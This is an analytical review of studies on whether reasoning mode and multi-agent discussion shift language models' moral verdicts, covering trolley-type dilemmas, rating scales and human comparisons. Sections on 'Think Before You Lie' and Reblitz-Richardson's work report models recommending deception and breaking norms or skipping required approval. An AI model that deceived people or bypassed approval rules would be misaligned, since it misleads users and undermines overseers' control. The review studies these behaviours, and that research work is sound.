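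GPT-5.5's rejection of the push is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models become more utilitarian as they become more capable. However, it is hard to compare with o3-mini's 71%, because o3-mini reasoned before answering and GPT-5.5 did not. All five of Madur's models are reasoning-trained, so there is also no model without that training to compare them with.

No published study appears to have tested matched ordinary and reasoning-trained models from a developer other than OpenAI on the footbridge case, using several wordings and counting refusals separately. There also seems to be no such study of models released by any developer in 2026. Himmelreich has already collected answers to the original prompts from 16 models by four providers, but has so far analysed only those from OpenAI's models.

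## Does switching reasoning on change the verdicts of the same model?

Himmelreich compared GPT-4o with o3 but could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in training. Turning thinking mode on and off in one checkpoint (a fixed version of a model's weights) leaves reasoning as the main difference.

The kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues shows how comparing different sets of models can exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Models gave the kidney to the patient without harmful habits in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without reasoning. But the 24.7% includes Llama 4 Scout, which they tested only without reasoning and which chose that patient almost every time. Excluding this model would lower the figure to about 17%, so it accounts for roughly half of the apparent effect.

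### One hundred scenarios in two modes

Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, running each three times with thinking mode on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Fifteen scenarios resemble the trolley problem, and 25 concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Another 20 come from ten cases worded two ways, and 30 come from ten cases with three versions of the person involved. The last ten are policy questions, such as whether to edit the genes of embryos. The models also chose the ethical framework behind each answer from a list of six.

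| Model | Setting, off → on | Mean reasoning tokens when on | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off → limit of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | none → medium | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal → low | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off → on | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off → on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

About 25 of 500 verdicts changed, or 5%. Some would have changed even without switching reasoning on. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to seven scenarios. If a model gives one verdict two-thirds of the time, two sets of three answers will have different majorities about 38% of the time. Seven such scenarios would produce two or three changes by chance. That is enough to explain the single changes in Claude and Gemini, but probably not the eight or nine in DeepSeek and Qwen.

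Madur concludes that reasoning changes the framework label on the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. Haidt's model would predict this, but the evidence is weak because the labels also varied between repeated answers in the same mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios. By the same calculation, variation on 22 scenarios would produce about eight changes by chance. A label with six options also has more ways to change than a verdict with two.

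The labels did not move in a common direction either. DeepSeek labelled 43% of its answers utilitarian without reasoning and 48% with it, while its deontological share rose from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5 used both labels more often with reasoning, with utilitarian rising from 30% to 34% and deontological from 41% to 43%, and used less common labels less often. Claude, Gemini and Qwen barely changed. No model's shift was statistically significant, so these results show no sign of the general move towards utilitarianism that Greene's theory predicts. But the models assigned these labels themselves, and the 25 changed verdicts include changes in both directions.

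### Do the models agree more when they reason?

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all the scenarios, alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

In instant mode (Madur's name for reasoning off or at its minimum), at least one model disagreed with the others on 21 scenarios. Reasoning raised alpha on these scenarios from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the increase includes zero (−0.05 to 0.36). A test that counted how many pairs of models agreed on each scenario was significant (*p* = 0.026), but Madur acknowledges that the result would not remain significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

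Some of this increase may be regression to the mean. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models' instant-mode answers had disagreed, and some of that disagreement was probably chance. A model that approves of an action 60% of the time might by chance reject it in two answers out of three, then mostly approve of it in the next set. Agreement on the other 79 scenarios was perfect by definition, so it could not rise, and it fell in four of them.

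Counting all 100 scenarios avoids the problem. Five models form ten pairs, which gives 1,000 pairs of verdicts in each mode. Reasoning added about 27 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios and removed 16 on the rest, a net gain of about 11 in 1,000.

### The footbridge and the taboos

Of the 25 changed verdicts, 21 were on scenarios where the models had disagreed. Reasoning changed about 20% of verdicts on these scenarios, compared with 1% on those where they had agreed. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because models are more likely to disagree on close calls and to change their verdicts on them in a second attempt.

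The disputed scenarios include the footbridge case, the loop case and several taboos, including desecrating a flag, consensual cannibalism and trade in body parts. Madur lists votes on individual scenarios only for instant mode, but some of the reasoning-mode votes can be inferred from the totals. Gemini changed only one verdict, on a trolley-type scenario where all five models had agreed, so with reasoning on it must still have approved of pushing the stranger off the footbridge and of these three taboo acts.

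With reasoning on, Claude changed one of its verdicts on the disputed scenarios. It had rejected the push and accepted the three taboo acts, so at least three of those four verdicts stayed the same. The totals do not show whether GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen still rejected the push with reasoning on.

### How much reasoning does the setting produce?

Qwen wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens per answer as Claude, which averaged 33, or about a sentence or two. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because reasoning has little effect on them or because it hardly reasoned. The settings were not equivalent either. Gemini's "off" setting was "minimal", which still allows a little reasoning. Madur describes all the "on" settings as each provider's lightest, but GPT-5.5 was on medium effort although it also has a low setting.

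A small amount of reasoning is enough to affect some models. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on norm-breaking under temptation, 64 tokens of moral reasoning lowered Llama-3.1's probability of choosing the violation by about 20 percentage points but had no clear effect on OLMo-3.

In both modes, Madur's prompt also told models to analyse the scenario carefully and to include two or three sentences of reasoning in the answer. The required format put the verdict first, so a model in instant mode that followed it wrote no reasons before giving its verdict. Still, the request for reasons might steer a model towards a verdict that is easy to defend, which would make the verdicts in the two modes more alike.

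A model may not reason even when a setting allows it to, as in the study of rules by Nunes and colleagues. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, counted reasoning tokens and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low effort wrote none in 96.5% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1%. When Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) argues more generally that users cannot see how much reasoning they receive or whether it contributed to the result. An experiment that reports only the setting may therefore be comparing two sets of answers given without reasoning.

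### A larger test of the utilitarian prediction

Huang's study provides more evidence about the direction of change. It covers 20 dilemmas, many drawn from historical events, with 1.35 million answers from ten models. In each dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The dilemmas concern sacrifices, redistributing money and assisted dying, but they do not include the footbridge case.

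The models rated how acceptable each course was, in 24 differently worded questions, and had to reply with a number alone. With reasoning off, these are direct answers in the strict sense, unlike Madur's. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other:

θ = acceptability of the course for the greater good − acceptability of following the rule

If a model rates the sacrifice at 7 out of 10 and the refusal at 4, θ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The highest settings that Huang tested on seven models changed the average θ over 18 dilemmas as follows. (Two dilemmas about a vet are left out because some models refused to answer them.)

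| Model | Setting, off → on | Median reasoning tokens when on | Change in θ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none → high | 194 | +0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none → high | 398 | +0.19 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none → high | 110 | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off → limit of 8,000 tokens | 717 | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off → limit of 8,000 tokens | 555 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
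| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off → maximum | 858 | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) |
| Claude Opus 5 | off → maximum | 139 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) |

Reasoning made all three GPT models, but none of the Claude models, more favourable to the greater good. The amount of reasoning does not explain the difference, because three of the four Claude models wrote more than any of the GPT models. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens in Madur's study. Here it wrote hundreds and its ratings still hardly changed, so too little reasoning was probably not the only reason they were stable in that study.

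The GPT models' shifts varied widely between dilemmas. Two versions of a dilemma called Medicine account for 31% to 56% of each model's average shift. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini more utilitarian on average, but it sharply strengthened the model's support for the rule in the Robin Hood dilemma, where its score moved from −0.31 to −0.84.

### Ratings and forced choices can disagree

Huang also asked the models whether they approved of or opposed each action, with the letters A and B standing for yes and no. After balancing for the letters, their order and the two verbs, the share of answers favouring the greater good rose with high reasoning effort from 36% to 54% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 53% to 65% in GPT-5.4 Mini and from 50% to 54% in GPT-5.5. The first two increases are several times the average effect of deliberation on people.

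But the share also rose in Claude Opus 5, from 53% to 67%, although its ratings did not change. With reasoning off, its choices depended partly on which letter stood for yes. Turning reasoning on almost eliminated this bias, and the choices followed the ratings more closely. In both modes, Opus 5 rated the greater good higher in the same 13 of 18 dilemmas (72%), close to the 67% it reached with reasoning. Reasoning seems to have brought its choices into line with its existing ratings.

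Luna's ratings did change. It rated the greater good higher in seven dilemmas without reasoning and in 11 with it. The four that switched were a lifeboat dilemma, a rope ladder dilemma and both versions of Medicine. An experiment that recorded only forced choices would have found similar shifts in Luna and Opus 5 and missed the difference in their ratings.

### Answers that depend on the form of the question

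Other comparisons also suggest that reasoning matters most when something besides the dilemma influences the direct answer. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer No both when Huang asked if it approved of an action and when Huang asked if it opposed the action. Reasoning reduced this bias from 0.91 to about 0.2, where 1 is the largest possible bias. Madur presented most scenarios in only one form, so reasoning may have changed some of those verdicts by weakening a similar bias.

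Reasoning also made verdicts more consistent when Madur varied who was involved. Without reasoning, DeepSeek treated the three versions of a case differently in three of the ten cases, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each did so in two. With reasoning, each of the three models did so in one. Madur recommends reasoning where fairness matters, but the improvement totals only four cases across the three models, and not every difference was unfair. DeepSeek excused theft by an unemployed parent with hungry children but not by a well-off professional who simply did not pay, which is a reasonable distinction because the parent was in need.

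*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested whether reasoning protects a model's judgments from an instruction to pursue profit. The instruction shifted the judgments of OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. Three models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. These results are preliminary, with ten trials per condition, but they suggest that reasoning may have no effect on a model whose direct answers are already stable, and a large effect on a more easily influenced model that has little to do with utilitarianism.

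## Why would deliberation move a model's verdict at all?

In Huang's study, reasoning made three GPT models more favourable to the greater good but barely changed the ratings of four Claude models. An explanation of why reasoning changes verdicts has to allow for both results, and there are four main candidates.

### Four explanations

Reasoning might make a model give more weight to the number of lives at stake. A model that answers the footbridge case immediately may react mostly to the word "push", whereas one that reasons first will probably write out that five people are about to die. If so, the effect of reasoning should grow with the number of people saved and disappear when one person dies to save one other. Reasoning should also make a model reject harm more often in congruent cases, where the harm does more damage than it prevents.

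Reasoning might also change a model's verdicts by replacing refusals and indecision with answers. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time when it answers directly, and otherwise says Yes and No equally often. If reasoning cuts its refusals to 20% and the answers stay evenly split, approval and rejection of the push both double from 20% to 40%. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the experiment doesn't allow refusals.

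A model might also be imitating people. If people who discuss trolley problems at length tend to end with a utilitarian argument, a model trained on their writing will tend to do the same when it reasons at length. Reasoning should then move verdicts in whatever direction human writing on the subject usually goes. Verdicts should shift the same way in all models trained on similar text, including base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. A request to reflect might even change the verdict before the model has written any reasoning.

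Finally, training may leave a model with a default answer that it tends to return to, and a long chain of thought gives it many opportunities to do so. Depending on training, the default could be utilitarian for one model and deontological for another. If this explanation is right, other disturbances, such as rewording the question, should push the verdict in the same direction as reasoning does.

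### Reasoning makes models more honest

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the defaults explanation. Models had to choose between an honest and a deceptive option when honesty meant giving something up. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. Correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. In another, a gamer can either report a bug and lose a match or exploit it and win the prize money.

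Six of the models were open and reasoned only when asked: Gemma 3 in three sizes, Qwen 3 in two, and Olmo 3 7B. To get a direct answer, Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the question. To get a reasoned answer, they told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length, then asked for a decision and read the same two probabilities.

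When the models answered directly, the honest option was the more likely one about 80% of the time, though less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made every family of models more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning-trained model, also became more honest when it reasoned, but the results were almost the same at low, medium and high effort.

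If models became more honest because they found good arguments for honesty, a reader should be able to predict their decisions from their arguments. Yuan and colleagues took chains of thought by the largest Gemma model, half of which ended in a deceptive recommendation, and cut each one off before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the ending from the remaining text, which averaged nearly 1,000 words. It correctly predicted 97% of the honest endings but only 53% of the deceptive ones.

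The reasoning was more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe 53% accuracy on deceptive endings as no better than chance. A rater that learned nothing from the text, and said "honest" often enough to get 97% of the honest endings right, would have got only 3% of the deceptive ones right. When Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time. So roughly half of the deceptive chains pointed clearly to their ending, and the other half looked like chains that end honestly.

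In one misleading chain of reasoning, a babysitter has let a vegetarian couple's child eat a chicken sandwich, and the parents ask who ate it. The model described lying as the more serious violation, but then recommended lying to protect the child and the babysitter's job.

For other models, Yuan and colleagues could not find a clean place to cut, so they kept the first 1,000 words, which sometimes included the decision. Accuracy on deceptive endings was then 81% for Qwen 3 30B and 73% for Olmo 3, still below the 99% and 93% on honest endings.

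### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose that deception is metastable, meaning that a deceptive answer lasts only until something disturbs it. They tested this by paraphrasing the dilemmas, sampling five chains of thought for each one, and adding a little random noise to the model's internal activations while it was writing. All three disturbances changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

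An invented example shows how this could make longer reasoning more honest without any persuasive arguments. Suppose that each sentence a model writes has a 10% chance of turning a deceptive answer honest and a 1% chance of turning an honest answer deceptive. If 80% of its direct answers are honest, the share after one sentence is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.812

Repeating the step gives 84% after 4 sentences, 89% after 16 and 91% after 64. The share then stays at 91% because as many answers change in one direction as in the other.

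Some of the evidence that deceptive answers are fragile is weaker than it looks, because deceptive answers will change more often under resampling whenever a model is usually honest. If a model has a 0.8 probability of answering each dilemma honestly, resampling a deceptive answer will produce an honest one 80% of the time, while resampling an honest answer will produce a deceptive one only 20% of the time.

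A sentence-by-sentence test avoids much of this problem. Yuan and colleagues took equal numbers of two kinds of reasoning chain, those in which the verdict moved towards honesty and those in which it moved towards deception, and forced an answer after every sentence. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones, even in chains that ended in deception.

The experimenters also took pairs of reasoning chains that had led to the same answer and moved the model's internal state gradually from the end of one chain to the end of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same throughout for every honest pair but for only 84% of deceptive pairs. In Olmo 3, the figures were 100% and 50%. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, showed no difference between honest and deceptive pairs until the experimenters added noise. Deceptive answers therefore seem to occupy smaller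 or more broken-up regions of the internal state space in some models, but not clearly in all.

When a model changed its answer after being told to deliberate, it had often done so before writing its first sentence, so in those cases the instruction alone was enough. This is hard to explain if the model needs time to work out an argument. It fits the defaults explanation if the instruction acts like a paraphrase that changes an unstable answer. It fits imitation equally well, because the instruction makes the text look like the start of careful moral advice, which usually favours honesty.

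Yuan and colleagues argue that the effect of reasoning depends more on the model than on the dilemma. When reasoning turned deception into honesty on a dilemma in at least one of two models, it did so in both only 17% of the time on average. But if reasoning had this effect on a random 15% of dilemmas in each model, the overlap would be lower still, at about 8%. Reasoning may therefore be more likely to change the answer on some dilemmas than on others, whichever model is answering.

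The study also doesn't establish why the models default to honesty. All of them had already been trained to follow instructions, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training may be why deceptive answers are fragile. Testing base models would help show whether they are right.

### Are people the other way round?

Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say become less honest when they have time to think. The first experiment they cite is from Capraro's *Does the truth come naturally?* (2016), which assigned 1,013 Americans to one of two groups and asked them to report their group's number. Telling the truth earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while lying earned the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9. Participants saw their number only on the screen where they had to answer. Of those who had to answer within five seconds, 56.7% told the truth,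 compared with 44.2% of those who had to wait at least 30 seconds.

Capraro explains this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Honesty usually benefits people who will meet again, so it becomes a habit, and people need time to work out that they would gain more by lying to a stranger. In this account, people give their learned default when they answer quickly and depart from it when they think, whereas Yuan and colleagues propose that models reach their default by reasoning.

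But hurried participants might have been honest only because they typed the number in front of them. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) tested this in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* by showing about half of 1,389 new participants the stranger's number, so that copying it would be a lie. They also changed the payments so that lying no longer increased the total. Among participants who saw their own number, 65.5% were honest under time pressure and 56.8% after a delay. Among those who saw the stranger's, 72.5% were honest under time pressure and 69.7% after a delay, which is not a reliable difference. Copying cannot explain the whole pattern, because hurried people who saw the stranger's number did not lie more. But time pressure was clearly linked to more honesty only among participants who saw their own number, and copying could also explain that result.

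Other experiments have found that intuition makes people less honest. Köbis (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. Pushing people towards intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but had no overall effect when the victim was another person. If half of people lie after thinking when the victim is abstract, a 46% increase in the odds means that about 59% lie intuitively.

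The contrast was sharper in the seven most precise experiments, where intuition increased lies against abstract victims and reduced lies against real people. However, all four of those experiments with real victims came from Capraro's own research, so they are not independent evidence.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the same idea on 764 people in China, who could earn more by misreporting a die roll. When the money came out of another participant's share, 31% cheated under time pressure and 29% without it. When nobody else lost money, the figures were 23% and 20%. Neither difference was reliable, and having a real victim increased cheating. The time pressure was mild, shortening the task only from 14 seconds to 10. But *Does Honesty Require Time?*, a 428-participant replication of an influential 2012 experiment, also found that time pressure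 did not increase cheating.

It is therefore unclear whether hurrying makes people more honest, less honest or neither, so the contrast with models is also uncertain. The tasks differ too, because people in these experiments kept what they gained by lying, while the models advised somebody else and had nothing to gain. For a closer comparison, people would need to advise the employee about the misplaced praise, but Köbis left out experiments with hypothetical scenarios like that one.

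### Does it matter what the model writes?

If reasoning works only by giving a model more chances to return to its default, other text of the same length might have a similar effect. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with temptations to break a norm, like the one about hospital waiting times.

The full set contained 248 scenarios with five kinds of pressure: to reach a goal dishonestly, to give in to a user who objects, to take a forbidden shortcut, to favour one's own group, and to complete a task in a way that harms an absent person. Each scenario had a matching version without the incentive. In 19% of the scenarios that tempted OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the model usually chose an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the matching versions.

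The five models were OLMo-3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning suppressed. To check the method, Reblitz-Richardson ordered each model to break the norm, which raised the probability of a violation by 50 to 62 percentage points. Across all scenarios, the incentive widened the gap between acting and judging by 1.8 points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 in Llama-3.1, but had no detectable effect on the other three.

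Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3 started from the same weights, but Meta did the further training for Llama-3.1 and the research institute Ai2 did it for Tulu 3. Only Llama-3.1 had the gap, so later training can change how a model acts under temptation even when the text it first learned from is the same.

In the test of deliberation, the two models with a gap wrote up to 512 tokens before acting. They either considered what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. A further control cut the restatement off partway, because the reasoning sometimes hit the token limit before it finished.

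| Change in the probability of breaking the norm, in percentage points (95% interval) | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning compared with restating | −7.7 (−11.7 to −3.7) | −35.0 (−39.5 to −30.7) |
| Reasoning compared with a cut-off restatement | −11.2 (−15.4 to −7.0) | −32.0 (−36.7 to −27.3) |
| Reasoning compared with restating, no incentive | −5.2 (−8.9 to −1.7) | −20.8 (−25.1 to −16.8) |

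The two models' results are not directly comparable, because each model was tested on the scenarios most likely to lead it to violations. OLMo-3 also finished its reasoning in only 8% of runs, compared with 90% for Llama-3.1. But within each model, both kinds of text covered the same situation at similar length, so neither extra computation nor a reminder of the facts can explain why moral reasoning reduced violations more.

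Part of the effect came from mentioning the norm at all. When OLMo-3's restatement began with a sentence naming the norm, violations fell by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning. (The interval for this share is wide, from 18% to 64%.)

Reasoning also brought the models' choices closer to their own judgments about what was right, as one might expect, since they had reasoned in writing before making those judgments too. It seems to have made both models follow norms more in general, and it did not specifically counter temptation. With reasoning, OLMo-3 committed about 72% as many violations as it did without reasoning when there was an incentive, and 73% as many when there was none. For Llama-3.1, the figures were 30% and 32%.

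Rakshit and colleagues, whose work Reblitz-Richardson discusses, found that reasoning alone did not make models' actions match their stated values. They measured broad values rather than judgments about individual cases, and did not compare reasoning with other text of the same length.

### When following the rule does harm

In most of the temptation scenarios, following the norm also does the least harm, so fewer violations could mean either more respect for rules or more concern for people. Reblitz-Richardson used 264 further scenarios to separate these explanations. In each, a written rule requires approval before the model may act, and waiting will cause a loss to someone who is absent. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which also follows the rule but is too late to prevent the loss.

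These scenarios are the closest either study comes to a sacrificial dilemma, because the rule and the consequences support different answers. All three models that faced them broke the rule less often when they reasoned, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made models more utilitarian. Compared with restating the situation, reasoning lowered the probability of preventing the loss by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 moved towards following the rule, while Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the approver and became slightly less likely to follow the rule and do nothing else.

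GPT-OSS-20B changed the most. It prevented the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered directly and in 65 when it reasoned. In 44 scenarios it switched between breaking the rule and simply following it, and 42 of those switches were towards following it. The size of this change is uncertain because GPT-OSS had no restatement as a control. The method of forcing a direct answer was also imperfect. In the main scenarios, only 69% of the forced choices matched the answer the model gave when it was free to write.

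### What this implies for sacrificial dilemmas

Refusals cannot explain the effects of reasoning on honesty or norm-breaking, because the main comparisons in both studies required a choice between fixed options. Refusals may matter in trolley experiments where a model can decline to answer. Indecision might play a small part in the honesty results. The models in Yuan and colleagues' study tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this tendency. But reasoning increased honesty almost regardless of the order, so this was not the main reason for the increase.

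A greater sensitivity to numbers does not explain these results either. Higher costs made direct answers less honest, so if reasoning gave all quantities more weight, a $100,000 loss should have reduced honesty further. Reasoning made models more honest instead. The explanation could still hold for dilemmas that compare numbers of lives, such as the self-driving-car cases, where reasoning led models to save the larger group more often.

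Imitation is a harder explanation to judge. The idea that models copy a human tendency to become more utilitarian on reflection fits badly with the approval scenarios, where reasoning moved models away from preventing harm. The broader idea that models copy careful human writing fits better, since people who write carefully about honesty or workplace rules probably tend to defend them. Neither study tested whether reasoning has the same effect on base models, which would be the most direct check.

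The defaults explanation fits best overall, with two reservations. First, the contrast between reasoning and restating shows that what a model writes matters, so drifting back to a stable answer cannot fully explain why verdicts change. Second, researchers can call any verdict a model reaches after reasoning its default, so the explanation makes a testable prediction only if they identify the default beforehand.

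A model's default in a sacrificial dilemma may also differ from its default in a dilemma about lying. Developers generally want their models to be honest, but they have no comparable consensus about the footbridge case. Different defaults could explain why reasoning changed the ratings of the GPT models that Huang tested but not those of the Claude models. But the developer alone does not determine the direction of the change. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS, which moved towards the rule in the approval scenarios, and the GPT models that moved towards the greater good in Huang's dilemmas. These results come from different models and involve different rules, since skipping an approval step hurts nobody, whereas pushing a man off a bridge kills him.

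An experimenter could use the footbridge case to test the explanations against each other. They would choose a model whose direct answers are divided, allow only Yes or No, and reword the question many times to find the more stable answer. The model would then either reason about the case or restate it, with five people on the track in some runs and fifty in others. If reasoning led to the stable answer whatever the number, that would support the defaults explanation. If reasoning increased approval much more with fifty people on the track, the number of lives would be the better explanation. If the base model showed the same shift, that would point to imitation.

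## Do models become more utilitarian when they deliberate together?

A model can reason about a dilemma alone, or several copies of it can discuss the dilemma before rating it. Psychologists have found that groups of people endorse sacrifices more readily than individuals do, and the models' ratings can be compared with this result.

### Groups of people

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) compared people's individual judgments of moral dilemmas with those they reached in groups, and found that the group judgments were more utilitarian. But according to the paper's highlights, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2021, discussion did not change what people thought individually. Some had consented to a verdict they did not accept, which the researchers call normative conformity. People were also less stressed after responding as a group,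 perhaps because shared responsibility makes a harm easier to endorse.

In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), Rokosz and colleagues tested whether groups care more about consequences than individuals do, care less about moral norms, or are less reluctant to act. They found only the first difference. In the study that Kara-Yakoubian describes, solitary reflection instead made people more sensitive to norms. Discussion may therefore affect people's verdicts differently from private thought.

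### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Rokosz and colleagues used the CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) as an extension of process dissociation. *C* is the probability that consequences decide the answer. *N* is the probability that a norm decides it when consequences do not. *I* is the probability that the person prefers to do nothing when neither consequences nor a norm decides the answer.

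In the footbridge case, acting has better consequences but breaks a norm. Someone who endorses the push either follows the consequences, or follows neither consequences nor norm and does not fall back on inaction:

*P*(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*) · (1 − *N*) · (1 − *I*)

If *C* is 0.2 and *N* and *I* are both 0.5, the probability of endorsing the push is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. If *C* rises to 0.4, the probability becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. If *N* falls to 0.125 instead, it becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.5, which is also 0.55. The result is the same if only *I* falls to 0.125. Only responses to other types of case can show which parameter has changed.

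| Probability of acting | At the start | *C* rises | *N* falls | *I* falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting does more good but breaks a norm | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Acting does more harm and breaks a norm | 20% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Acting does more good and a norm requires it | 80% | 85% | 65% | 95% |

Baron and Goodwin, in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the method depends on many "perverse" answers, such as acting when the consequences and the norm both oppose it. They think these answers come from ambiguous cases, which people interpret differently. If so, a group that discusses an ambiguous case might understand it better and give fewer perverse answers. The model's estimate of *C* would then rise, even though nobody had come to care more about consequences.

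### Copies of one model in discussion

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on six models, all released by April 2025. Four were ordinary models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4.1) and two were reasoning-trained (Qwen3 32B and QwQ).

In the solo condition, a model wrote a detailed argument and then rated the decision in the dilemma from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model took turns discussing the dilemma for six rounds, ending each turn with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. Both conditions included written reasoning, so the comparison measures what discussion adds.

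Across all the dilemmas, groups gave higher ratings than solo models, with a shift of 0.31 on the log-odds scale. Odds are the probability of something happening divided by the probability of it not happening. The shift multiplies the odds of a rating above a given point by about 1.36, and the analysis assumes the same multiplier at every point on the rating scale. If a solo model rates 20% of decisions above 4, its odds of doing so are 0.25. In a group, the odds would be 0.34, a probability of 25%.

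The shift came from personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms one person to save others. In these dilemmas it was 0.59, enough to raise 20% to 31%, and did not differ reliably between pairs and triads. Impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, showed no significant change. Keshmirian and colleagues' conference poster, which presents the later published version, gives similar figures of 0.64 for personal dilemmas and −0.02 for impersonal ones. Greene's theory predicts this difference if discussion works like further controlled reasoning.

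Before discussion, the models mostly disapproved. Their average solo ratings of personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the scale's midpoint of 4. QwQ's solo ratings were 1.62 log-odds units above Qwen2.5's, a far larger difference than discussion made in either model. Qwen3, the other reasoning-trained model, gave these dilemmas about the same solo ratings as Qwen2.5.

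The increase did not extend to every kind of harm. On a separate set of dilemmas about harmful actions and omissions, Qwen3 groups approved of harmful actions more than solo models did (+1.59), but Qwen2.5 groups approved of them less (−1.23). GPT-4.1 groups were much less approving of harmful omissions (−1.92), such as hiding a partner's betrayal from a friend to preserve the relationship.

### More concern for everyone, or less objection to harm?

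Kahane and colleagues designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two attitudes that sacrificial dilemmas conflate. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, including strangers. Instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people as a means of helping more people. Keshmirian and colleagues had models rate their agreement with the scale's statements, both alone and in groups.

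| Shift from solo to group, in log-odds | Personal dilemmas | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +1.65 | −0.27 (not significant) | +3.35 |
| Qwen3 | +1.23 | +0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.80 | −5.36 | +1.63 |
| QwQ | +0.69 | −0.77 | +2.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.68 | −0.23 (not significant) | +1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.57 (triads only) | −1.15 | +1.67 |

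Five of the six models became more willing to accept harm as a means. The exception, Qwen3, had the second-largest shift in personal dilemmas, so this change in attitude cannot explain the shift in every model.

The results on impartial beneficence are hard to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues write that it rose significantly across all the models together, and "enhanced impartiality" is listed as one profile in the published abstract. Yet in the figures for individual models, it clearly fell in three and clearly rose in none. A reversed sign might explain the contradiction. If the individual figures are correct, the groups grew more tolerant of harm without showing more concern for everyone. Kahane's objection to reading sacrificial verdicts as concern for the greater good would then apply to them too. Capraro, Everett and Earp found a similar split in people in their experiment on intuition.

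The CNI results do not settle the matter either. In the first version of the paper, Keshmirian and colleagues compared ratings across the four types of case without estimating *C*, *N* or *I*. When they pooled the models, ratings rose significantly only in cases where acting does more good and respects the norm. They took this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in human groups. But in the worked example, approval in such cases rises when *C* rises and rises further when *I* falls, so a weaker preference for inaction would fit the result at least as well. An increase in *C* should also have raised approval in cases where acting does more good but breaks a norm, and those showed no significant increase.

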